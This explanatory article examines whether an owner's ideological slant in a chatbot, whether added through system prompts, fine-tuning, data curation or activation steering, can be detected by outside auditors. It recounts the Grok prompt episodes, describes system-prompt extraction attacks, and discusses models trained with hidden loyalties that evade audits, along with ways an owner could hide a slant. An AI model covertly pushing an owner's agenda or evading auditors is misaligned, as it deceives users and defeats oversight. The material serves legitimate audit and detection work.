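# Would Ideological Steering Through Fine-Tuning Instead of Prompts Be Detectable?

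## What is an owner-imposed slant, and how can it get into a model?

A language model, such as those behind the chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its owner is the company or person who controls its training and deployment. An owner-imposed slant is a systematic tilt that the owner gives the model's answers toward an ideological position, party, state or person.

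An owner can slant a model by writing a hidden instruction, training the model further, choosing the texts it learns from, or altering its internal state while it runs. Users might see much the same answers in all four cases, but the methods leave different traces, and some traces are easier for an outsider to find than others.

### From raw text to a running assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The result is called a base model, and it can only continue the text it receives. If a user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work", a base model treats the message as a passage to extend because nothing has marked it as one side of a conversation, as the University of New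 Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) explains.

Base models can produce strongly partisan text without consistently favoring one side. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with "Medicare for All would", and the output predicted a disaster for the American people. The same model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege".

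Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant. They show the model sample conversations, then train it toward answers that people prefer or a scoring program rates highly. Meta did this to Llama over several rounds, and the resulting assistant responded to Tam's two openings with a neutral description of the policy and a list of arguments on both sides.

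At deployment, the provider places a system prompt, which users usually cannot see, before every conversation. The serving software passes the whole text through the weights, and the model computes activations, which are long, temporary lists of numbers specific to that text. According to UT Austin's *How models are made*, the difference between two such lists is a direction with meaning. Because activations depend on the text, an answer depends on more than the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, warns of "configuration drift", which includes changes to prompts, filters and routing that alter behaviour while the weights stay the same.

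### One slant, delivered four ways

Suppose an owner wants its assistant to favour one side on a single issue, by leaning against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Chatbots can argue that side on request, as four commercial models did in conversation with volunteers in an experiment for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). This owner wants a subtler slant, in which the assistant dwells on lost jobs and passes quickly over higher pay when asked about the increase. Every sentence could be true, and the slant would lie in the pattern across many answers.

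The system prompt is the easiest place to add a slant, because the owner can write a line such as "when minimum wages come up, stress the job losses" in minutes. Such prompts can have a large effect. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared models under a prompt favouring government power and a prompt favouring individual rights. In English, their average endorsement of limits on rights differed by 3.10 points on a five-point scale, with Claude Sonnet 4's changing least. The "South Africa" episode at xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, also began in a system prompt.

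To use fine-tuning, the owner writes or generates answers that play up the costs of a higher minimum wage and trains the model on them. This can take little data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, shifted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with sets of 50 to 200 question-and-answer pairs. An owner can also select slanted answers instead of writing them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) took several candidate answers to each political question, scored how conservative rather than liberal each one's arguments were, and used a coefficient on that score to decide which answers went into training, so the owner's preference was a single number in a data-selection script.

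Data curation means choosing, filtering or adding the texts a model learns from. Here the owner might drop articles that report few job losses from past wage rises, or add extra copies of articles that report many. Doing this before pretraining is very expensive if it requires a training run the owner wouldn't otherwise have done. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models, out of roughly $5 billion of research computing. The most expensive single run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. But an owner who was going to train a new model anyway pays extra only for the filter. Owners can also curate fine-tuning data, in which case curation and fine-tuning overlap.

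Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. The owner runs the model on passages for and against the increase, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The serving software then adds a multiple of that difference to the activations whenever the model runs. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, needed only eight pairs of contrasting replies and one graphics processor to find a single internal unit that made a chatbot character colder or warmer. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifts in ideological leaning from altering a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, while it runs. Steering is less dependable than a prompt, especially for specific targets, and a slant on one policy question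 is fairly specific. In tests on a 9-billion-parameter Google model for *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompts scored about 3.0 on both coarse and very specific targets, while the three steering methods scored between 1.67 and 2.94 on coarse targets and between 0.05 and 1.72 on very specific ones.

| Route | How the owner reverses it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Deletes the line; new conversations start without it | A text, in a configuration file and in any logs that include the prompt |
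| Fine-tuning | Restores the earlier weights from a copy, or trains again | Changed weights, plus the examples or scoring rule behind them |
| Data curation | Trains again from the stage at which the texts went in | A dataset and its filter; there may be no unslanted earlier version |
| Activation steering | Switches the addition off; the weights never changed | A setting in the serving software and a stored list of numbers |

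*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence an AI system leaves by how fast it disappears. Activations disappear first, since the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. The full prompt is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody logs it. Weights are stable, and training data is even more stable. This durable evidence is often the most informative about where a behaviour came from, but it usually stays with the developer.

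Out of Control's *How to Prevent Woke AI*, a blog series on political manipulation of AI, gives what it calls "vibe-based" ratings of how easily people could trace a slant to its source. By these ratings, insiders could readily trace a slant in a system prompt and could often trace one in fine-tuning. A slant from data selection would be hard even for insiders to trace, unless they could see how the developer chose the data. The ratings do not cover activation steering, but their order fits the table.

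### Lean, cause and intent

Auditors may try to establish whether a model's answers lean or have shifted, which route caused this, or whether anyone intended it. Each question requires different evidence, but in public arguments about biased chatbots, people often infer intent from the lean alone.

Calling an answer slanted requires a standard of neutrality, and people disagree about the standard. A shift is easier to establish because the model can be compared with an earlier version of itself. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of models from seven developers by describing disputes between two countries and asking which had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from near neutral as a base model to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, the change was in the direction one might expect from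 the developer's home country, although only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. This is good evidence of a shift and suggests that it arose in the training after pretraining, but it doesn't show whether anyone at Alibaba intended it.

Finding the cause can be hard even when the harm is obvious. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial assistant that begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The company that built the model traces the behaviour to corrupted fine-tuning examples. A regulator who sees only the assistant's replies can show that the steering is systematic, but cannot tell whether it comes from the model or its input.

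Intent matters because rules can depend on it. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum on federal purchases of language models, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. Guidance from the Department of Energy (2026) applies the same principle to that department's contracting. An auditor who found our owner's assistant leaning against the $15 wage would still need to show that the slant was intentional to establish a breach.

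Models also lean politically without anyone having chosen it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the open training data of three model families and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with the positions the models took. That does not prove the data caused the answers, but it makes an unplanned cause quite plausible. Model size also seems to matter. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) gave several models a German voting-advice quiz and found that the larger ones sided more strongly with left-leaning parties. Even training meant to be balanced can shift a model's politics. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers written to be balanced, it ended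 up to the right of where it had started.

To show intent, an auditor would need documentary evidence, such as the instructions given to the people who rated answers, the rule used to filter the data, or messages between staff. A slanted system prompt comes closest to proving intent by itself, because someone had to write the slanted instruction.

### Broad slants, narrow slants and what an auditor can see

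A slant can be broad, showing across many ordinary questions, or narrow, appearing only under a trigger condition such as a topic, a trait of the user or a particular phrase. The minimum-wage slant is narrow by topic, and the owner could make it narrower by confining it to users who mention living in a swing state. But the economics examples that Graham and colleagues used also shifted GPT-4.1's answers on criminal justice and the environment, so an owner who fine-tunes on wages may also slant answers on many other topics, giving an auditor more to find.

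How much an auditor can find also depends on access, which forms a rough ladder:

1. Public chat gives the auditor the finished product, with the weights, system prompt and filters all mixed together.
2. A developer interface lets the auditor send thousands of questions automatically, usually with a system prompt of the auditor's own choosing. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of possible next words.
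3. Downloadable weights let the auditor run the model privately and inspect its activations. The prompt and steering settings in the owner's live service remain out of sight.
4. Weights plus a reference model, meaning an earlier or unslanted version, allow the auditor to look for what changed between the two.
5. Training data and logs can connect a change to the examples, prompts or settings that produced it, and sometimes to a decision.

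The lowest level of access is what auditors call black-box access, where they can only query the model. With white-box access, they can also inspect its weights and activations. Access doesn't always fit these levels, since someone may hold the weights but no logs, or the reverse. At the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators had only black-box access through a developer interface. The US purchasing rule does little to expand that access. Agencies should avoid making vendors disclose model weights where practicable, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), so a rule about intent depends largely on what vendors choose to disclose.

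How much an auditor gains from more access depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits while varying the access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own detection model. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring how differently a simple classifier treated two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who secretly returned the response to a different input. By analogy, an auditor might be able to measure a broad slant from outside with enough well-chosen questions, but would need to look inside to catch an owner who tampers with the audit.

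### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when an auditor flags a model that has no hidden slant, and a false negative occurs when the auditor misses a slant that is there. How likely a flagged model is to have a hidden slant depends on both error rates and on how common such slants are.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested language models as judges of whether an answer contained a hidden agenda. When GPT-4.1 knew which kind of manipulation to look for, it wrongly flagged 10% of clean answers and missed 12% of manipulative ones. Suppose an auditor gives a judge with those error rates 1,000 answers about the minimum wage, of which 50 are slanted. The judge catches 44 and misses 6. It also flags 95 of the 950 clean answers. Of 139 flags, only 44 are right, or 32%. If half the answers had been slanted, the same judge would have been right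 about 90% of the time. In general, with π for the share of answers that are slanted,

precision = (hit rate × π) / (hit rate × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)),

where precision is the share of flags that are correct. At a prevalence of 1% it falls to about 8%. Without knowing what kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-4.1 did worse on both counts, with 19% false positives and 20% misses. The newer GPT-5.4 cut the false positives to 10% but missed 27%.

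When an auditor pools many answers to judge a whole model, chance errors largely cancel, but errors that all push the same way do not. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) changed only the contested terms in political questions, and open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of matched comparisons. An auditor who asks about the minimum wage in one camp's vocabulary may therefore record a slant that the wording produced, however many questions they ask.

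A test can also be poor even if it produces no false positives. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five questioning techniques raised no false alarms on ordinary models but missed every model trained to serve a hidden principal (the party whose interests it favours) until the auditors were told more about whom to look for.

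## How easily is a slant in the system prompt found?

A system prompt is text, so an auditor may be able to read a slanted instruction directly instead of inferring the slant from thousands of answers. The best-documented examples come from Grok, xAI's chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X.

### The Grok episodes of 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that the output cited an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, confirmed that an employee had changed the prompt. He said the company reversed the change once users pointed it out.

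The May episode was easier to notice. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, the account kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers. It did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok gave a number and then moved on to South Africa without transition (Fortune, 2025).

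xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the edit had got round the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to tighten the review and to staff a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. But the company did not name the person or explain exactly what had changed, VentureBeat noted. Nor did it clarify whether the same edit lay behind replies that week questioning the Holocaust death toll, according to The Decoder (2025). So outsiders correctly guessed within a day or so that someone had tampered with the prompt, but they had to rely on xAI's description of the instruction.

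By July xAI was publishing its prompts, so outsiders could read any changes. Around the July 4 weekend, the company added lines telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI dated the change to Monday, July 7. By the next morning, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) had reported users' complaints in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. One user had received a reply calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental". On July 8 Grok also posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took the bot offline that evening.

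Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, guessed on July 10 that the new lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims in Grok's published prompt were to blame. Two days later, xAI instead blamed an update elsewhere in its software. The update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. After experimenting with the prompt, xAI held three of those instructions responsible. These included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Willison found that these instructions had never appeared in the prompts xAI published.

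xAI then removed the old code and published a new prompt. It did not abandon the line about politically incorrect claims, which was still in Grok 4's published prompt in mid-July, as MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* shows. Musk also doubted that the prompt was the whole problem. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through it, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative reproduced. Finding a slanted instruction, then, doesn't establish how much of the behaviour it explains.

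### Why prompts leak

A model can copy from any part of the text it receives, including the system prompt, so sometimes a user can get the prompt just by asking. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for an exact copy of its prompt in several ways and got the same result each time, whereas an invented prompt would probably have varied.

Many people extract system prompts as a hobby. One public collection on GitHub has 22 contributors and covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, according to Trendshift's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*. An owner who puts a political instruction in a widely used prompt has to expect some of these people to look for it.

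A prompt edit also takes effect at once. Hansen told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it can alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update of the model. Fine-tuning often reaches users as part of a new model, when many other features of the answers change too. After a prompt edit, the same model suddenly answers differently, so the change is easier to notice and to attribute to a particular cause.

The effects can also be crude, because the instruction is part of every conversation, including those about baseball. But Grok's failures are a biased sample of slanted prompts, since people know about them because they went wrong in public. The line from our earlier example, "when minimum wages come up, stress the job losses", would affect only answers about minimum wages. It would produce no strange replies about HBO, so an auditor would have much less reason to look for the prompt.

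### How far to trust an extracted prompt

Researchers can test extraction by giving a model a known prompt and measuring how much of it they recover. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) counted an attempt as successful if the recovered text scored at least 0.9 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. On a set of synthetic prompts, attacks against undefended models succeeded 45.5% to 87% of the time. With defences, such as filtering the system prompt out of replies, the rate fell to between 0 and 10%.

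A more persistent attacker may do better. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent try to extract system prompts with a choice of 28 techniques, ranging from a plain request to long conversations that built up to one. The agent favoured techniques that had already worked on the model it was attacking, but still tried ones it had neglected. It succeeded on all 41 commercial models in the study.

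That result is weaker than it sounds because, for most of these models, the researchers had no true prompt to compare with. They counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts produced similar descriptions. Only Grok returned its actual prompt text. Another 29% of the extractions contained specific rules, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines to be helpful and avoid harm. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer.

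Some of this text may not describe a real prompt. The agent reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and callers who use a developer interface usually supply their own system prompt. A model with no hidden prompt could still give a consistent account of habits it had learned in training, so agreement on exact wording is much stronger evidence of a hidden prompt than agreement between paraphrases, which is weak. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) relied on exact agreement when requests in several languages produced an identical prompt from a commercial service, but conceded that outsiders generally cannot verify such extractions.

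Zheng and colleagues compared some of their extracted prompts with the true ones. Their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the version xAI had published. For two coding assistants with public source code, the scores were 0.87 and 0.67. In a controlled test on four leading models, the average was 0.72 without defences and 0.68 when the prompt included an instruction not to reveal it. A detailed briefing on the attacks lowered the average to 0.59. Telling a model to keep its prompt secret evidently does little by itself, though an owner can also put a filter outside the model.

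These scores measure how well an extraction captures the whole prompt, but an auditor looking for political slant may care about one sentence. The main prompt that the team obtained from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had 6,973 tokens (words or parts of words). Our nine-word instruction about the minimum wage would make up well under 1% of a prompt that long, so an extraction could omit it and still score very highly.

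### What companies publish

Outsiders can skip much of this work when a developer publishes its system prompts. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Readers can therefore compare versions. In April 2026, Willison turned the archive into a dated series of files and used it to list the changes between the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

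Readers can also check how a company handles subjects in which it has a stake. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models to comply with US export controls. In its prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted that August, Anthropic tells the model to give "a fair, accurate account" of the controls without personal opinions and to point users to the company's own statement. People who disagree about whether that is neutral can refer to the exact wording.

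xAI went further than Anthropic for a while. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited it with regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products, including text that it adds when outside developers use the model. That practice appears to have lapsed. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update to its prompt collection, although the company had updated other projects there that same month. The prompts could have stayed the same for ten months, but this seems unlikely for a company that revised them repeatedly in July 2025. Willison was already describing Anthropic in April 2026 as the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products.

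The Future of Life Institute found no such transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Some companies that keep their chat prompts private expose others. For example, Willison found a line in the readable instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that forbids talk of goblins and raccoons unless clearly relevant. The EU's code of practice for AI calls for signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

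### What a published or extracted prompt can miss

A published prompt can differ from the one a company actually serves, and the July episode showed that this can happen without any intent to deceive. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, which Willison called inadequate. An owner could also deliberately publish one prompt and serve another.

Even an accurate published prompt may be incomplete. Anthropic's published prompts cover the Claude apps but not its developer interface, and they have left out the descriptions of tools the model can use. OpenAI's GPT-5 received hidden text through the developer interface even when the developer wrote a system prompt. Willison confirmed part of the hidden text in August 2025 by asking the model for the current date, which it could not have learned in training. Another user extracted what seemed to be the rest, including a setting for answer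 length.

Companies can also vary the prompt from user to user. In late 2024 Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, according to a security report that Willison summarised. The owner in our example could use location to add the minimum-wage line only for people in swing states. Everyone else who extracted the prompt would get the same text, without that line.

Users cannot always get a product to show its prompt. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, then available on a $300-a-month plan, answered a request for its prompt with "Unable to show system prompt". This seemed to contradict Babuschkin's earlier statement that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected, but outsiders could not tell whether xAI was hiding anything. Willison later added that the cause might be a display fault, and that text resembling the prompt might have come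 from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

### Are slanted prompts easy to detect?

A slant in the system prompt is easy to find if the owner serves the same text to everyone and leaves it unprotected. Someone would probably extract our minimum-wage line from a popular chatbot fairly soon, and its wording would reveal the slant even if no one had noticed anything odd in the answers. Discovery becomes much less likely if the owner filters the output and adds the line only for selected users, neither of which requires retraining the model. Even then, an employee could disclose the line or someone could find it in logs.

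A system prompt instruction is unusually good evidence of intent once someone obtains it. A UK lawmaker's case against xAI over sexualised images relies on prompt text that allegedly told Grok to "assume good intent", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). A politically slanted instruction would also be evidence of intent, though not necessarily the leadership's. In February and May 2025, xAI attributed edits to Grok's prompt to people acting without approval.

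Finding a slanted instruction in the system prompt is much stronger evidence of steering than finding none is evidence against it. The auditor may have missed a line or received a different version than other users did. If the slant comes from fine-tuning, there may be no instruction for the model to repeat.

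## Does a slant from fine-tuning show when the model is questioned?

Fine-tuning leaves no prompt instruction to extract, so an outsider who suspects a slant has to ask the model many questions and analyse the answers. In principle, this behavioural probing can detect a slant however it was introduced, because a hidden prompt instruction about job losses and a training set about job losses should both produce answers that dwell on job losses.

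### Quizzes, mirrored requests and open questions

The simplest method is to give the model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". The model must choose an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the website turns the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. Forcing a choice gets round evasive replies. In *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) asked unmodified models for their political opinions. Many replied that they had none, yet the base versions tended to score slightly left of centre on the quiz. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave similar quizzes to seven chatbots and found that most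 had safeguards against taking sides, though these were easy to get round except in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

But people rarely ask a chatbot to rate statements. Our owner's assistant could select "agree" on a quiz question about raising the minimum wage and still focus most of its answers on job losses.

Mirrored requests come closer to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair approaching its topic from opposing sides. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, the two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The choice of judge made little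 difference. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual verdicts, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

A mirrored test could still miss the minimum-wage slant. A user who asks for the best case for a $15 minimum wage has told the model which side to argue, and the model may argue it very well. The slant shows when the user lets the model choose what to emphasize.

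Open questions cover that situation. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias. One kind, "asymmetric coverage", means stressing one perspective where several are legitimate and the user has not asked for just one, which is very close to our owner's slant. It was among the three kinds that OpenAI found most often. OpenAI's older models scored as high as 0.138, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero either.

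### Why tests of the same chatbots disagree

OpenAI also applied its method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. Eight months later, the Washington Post got a very different result. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen political questions to leading models, limited each answer to 30 words, and judged by hand whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies that model as GPT-5.5 and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

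The two OpenAI figures conflict less than they seem to. Most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics, which keeps the first figure low, and a 30-word limit leaves little room for a second point of view. Anthropic complained that the Post's test did not reflect normal use and that Claude usually has more room for context. But Gemini's answers included both sides within the limit, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, although the Post had asked each model each question five times and found the results fairly stable.

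Tests can disagree even about the direction of a slant. In the Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. A month earlier, Forum AI had put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots and found that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors measured public perception instead, and found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers on contentious topics, as Harrison (2025) reported.

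In the Post's test, Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, even though Gab advertises it as built on conservative principles. Gab may have failed to slant its model, or it may have started with a left-leaning model and pushed it part of the way to the right. A single measurement cannot distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't show where the model started, so an auditor needs at least two to detect a push.

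### Scores that move for other reasons

Comparing two measurements is useful only if scores stay stable when nobody has tried to change the model's politics. The Political Compass Test does badly on this. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, half politically charged and half neutral. They gave the test to the original and fine-tuned versions with ten wordings of the instructions, which produced about 2,700 completed tests.

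Rewording the instructions strongly affected the scores, especially the economic ones. Fine-tuning did too, but the content of the training data hardly mattered. Across both scores for every model and task, neutral data significantly shifted scores in 26 of 32 comparisons and political data in 24. People don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, as Kamal and colleagues point out, so it is doubtful that the quiz measures the same thing in models as in people.

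Ideological training may still be detectable despite this finding. The political datasets contained a lot of political content but weren't designed to push a model to one side, and the count records only whether a score moved, not how far or in which direction. But the finding does make a change in a chatbot's quiz score after an update weaker evidence of deliberate steering, since training on customer-service conversations could also move the score. Auditors can guard against this mistake by using many wordings and by also checking open answers for a consistent direction.

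### What ideological fine-tuning does to the answers

When researchers have trained models to take a political side, the slant has been easy to see. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) trained two small open models on material derived from Truth Social, a conservative social network, or from left-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model filtered the posts and wrote a preferred and a rejected answer to each instruction. Fewer than 3,000 of these pairs and a single graphics processor were enough to push the models either way. GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 for strongly left to 20 for strongly right, and the ratings of the right-trained models climbed toward 20. The questions were blunt, such as asking for the model's view of Donald Trump, so almost any audit would have caught the change.

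In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) scored models from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share of left-leaning answers from the share of right-leaning ones. After they trained GPT-3.5 on right-leaning examples, its score on economic questions moved in some cases by nearly 2, the largest shift possible. Models shifted across topics even when trained on as few as 100 examples, or when slanted examples made up only 2% of a larger training set. The training answers avoided overt political labels, so someone skimming the data might have thought them neutral.

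Neither experiment shows whether a trained slant is more or less visible than a prompted one. Korver and colleagues came closer by slanting the same two models with both fine-tuning and prompting. They fine-tuned the models on the PoliTune data and prompted them with one sentence telling the model to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. Both methods moved the quiz scores in the intended direction. The prompted models tended to score to the left of the trained ones whichever side the team was aiming for, probably because a prompt leaves the model's original lean in place.

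Prompting and fine-tuning differed more in their side effects. Korver and colleagues had the models complete sentences about 40 imaginary Americans, describing each person once as liberal and once as conservative. They then measured the gap in how positive the completions were, from 0 (equal treatment) to 10. For Mistral-7B, the gap in favour of its own side was 3.25 when prompted to the left and 2.50 when prompted to the right. With fine-tuning, the gaps were 1.25 and 0.50. An auditor looking for open hostility would therefore have found the trained slants harder to spot. But telling a model to act as a partisan encourages caricature, and our owner's line about job losses would probably produce much less of it.

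Another sign of the training was that some models got worse at reasoning. Right-leaning training cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on logic questions from 51% to 27% but barely affected Llama3-8B. Korver and colleagues blame the drop on the quality of the social media data. A careful owner can avoid the problem. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 200 measured, factually defensible answers about economics, its score on a standard set of maths problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

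Graham and colleagues also made the closest comparison of training and prompting, drawing on the same set of examples for both. They trained one copy of the model on the full set and put five of the examples in another copy's system prompt. On new questions about economics, the prompt reproduced most of the shift that training had caused. On other subjects, training generally moved the answers further. An auditor who asked only about economics would therefore see much the same slant in either copy. Neither this study nor Korver's had an auditor who did not know what to look for question the two versions, so the results show how far the answers moved but not how often an auditor would notice.

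### Testing for a change instead of a lean

An auditor can also ask whether a model's answers have changed at all, without first deciding what counts as left or right. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. The auditor fixes a few open questions on a sensitive topic. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment, such as "What role do you think government should play in addressing economic inequality?"
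2. The auditor puts each question to the model k times and stores the answers as a baseline. Later, the auditor collects another k answers to each question.
3. An embedding model converts every answer into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch to get μ₁ and μ₂, and computes their cosine similarity, s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖). It equals 1 when the two averages point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.
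5. For each question, the auditor mixes the old and new answers, deals them at random into two groups of k, and computes the similarity again. A computer repeats this many times. If nothing has changed, the real split into old and new should look like one of these random splits.
6. The p-value is the share of random splits whose similarity is as low as the real one or lower. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the model has changed.

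Shuffling within each question ensures that answers are compared only with other answers to the same question. This matters because answers about schools would differ from answers about taxes even without a slant.

Kröger and Barkett simulated changes by editing the system prompt, and left some prompts unchanged to measure false alarms. In one experiment, the edit gave the model a religious identity. In another, it told the model to believe a conspiracy theory and let the belief influence its answers without mentioning it. The last experiment used Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

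| Experiment | Model | Changed prompts caught | Unchanged prompts wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious identity | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious identity | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious identity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
| Conspiracy belief | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Conspiracy belief | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
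| Conspiracy belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
| Rewritten Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

The conspiracy results are the most impressive because the questions were about general politics and never mentioned the theory in the prompt. The Grok result is weaker than its perfect score suggests, because all 37 changed prompts were the same rewritten text. The result shows only that the test can reliably detect one fairly heavy-handed slant.

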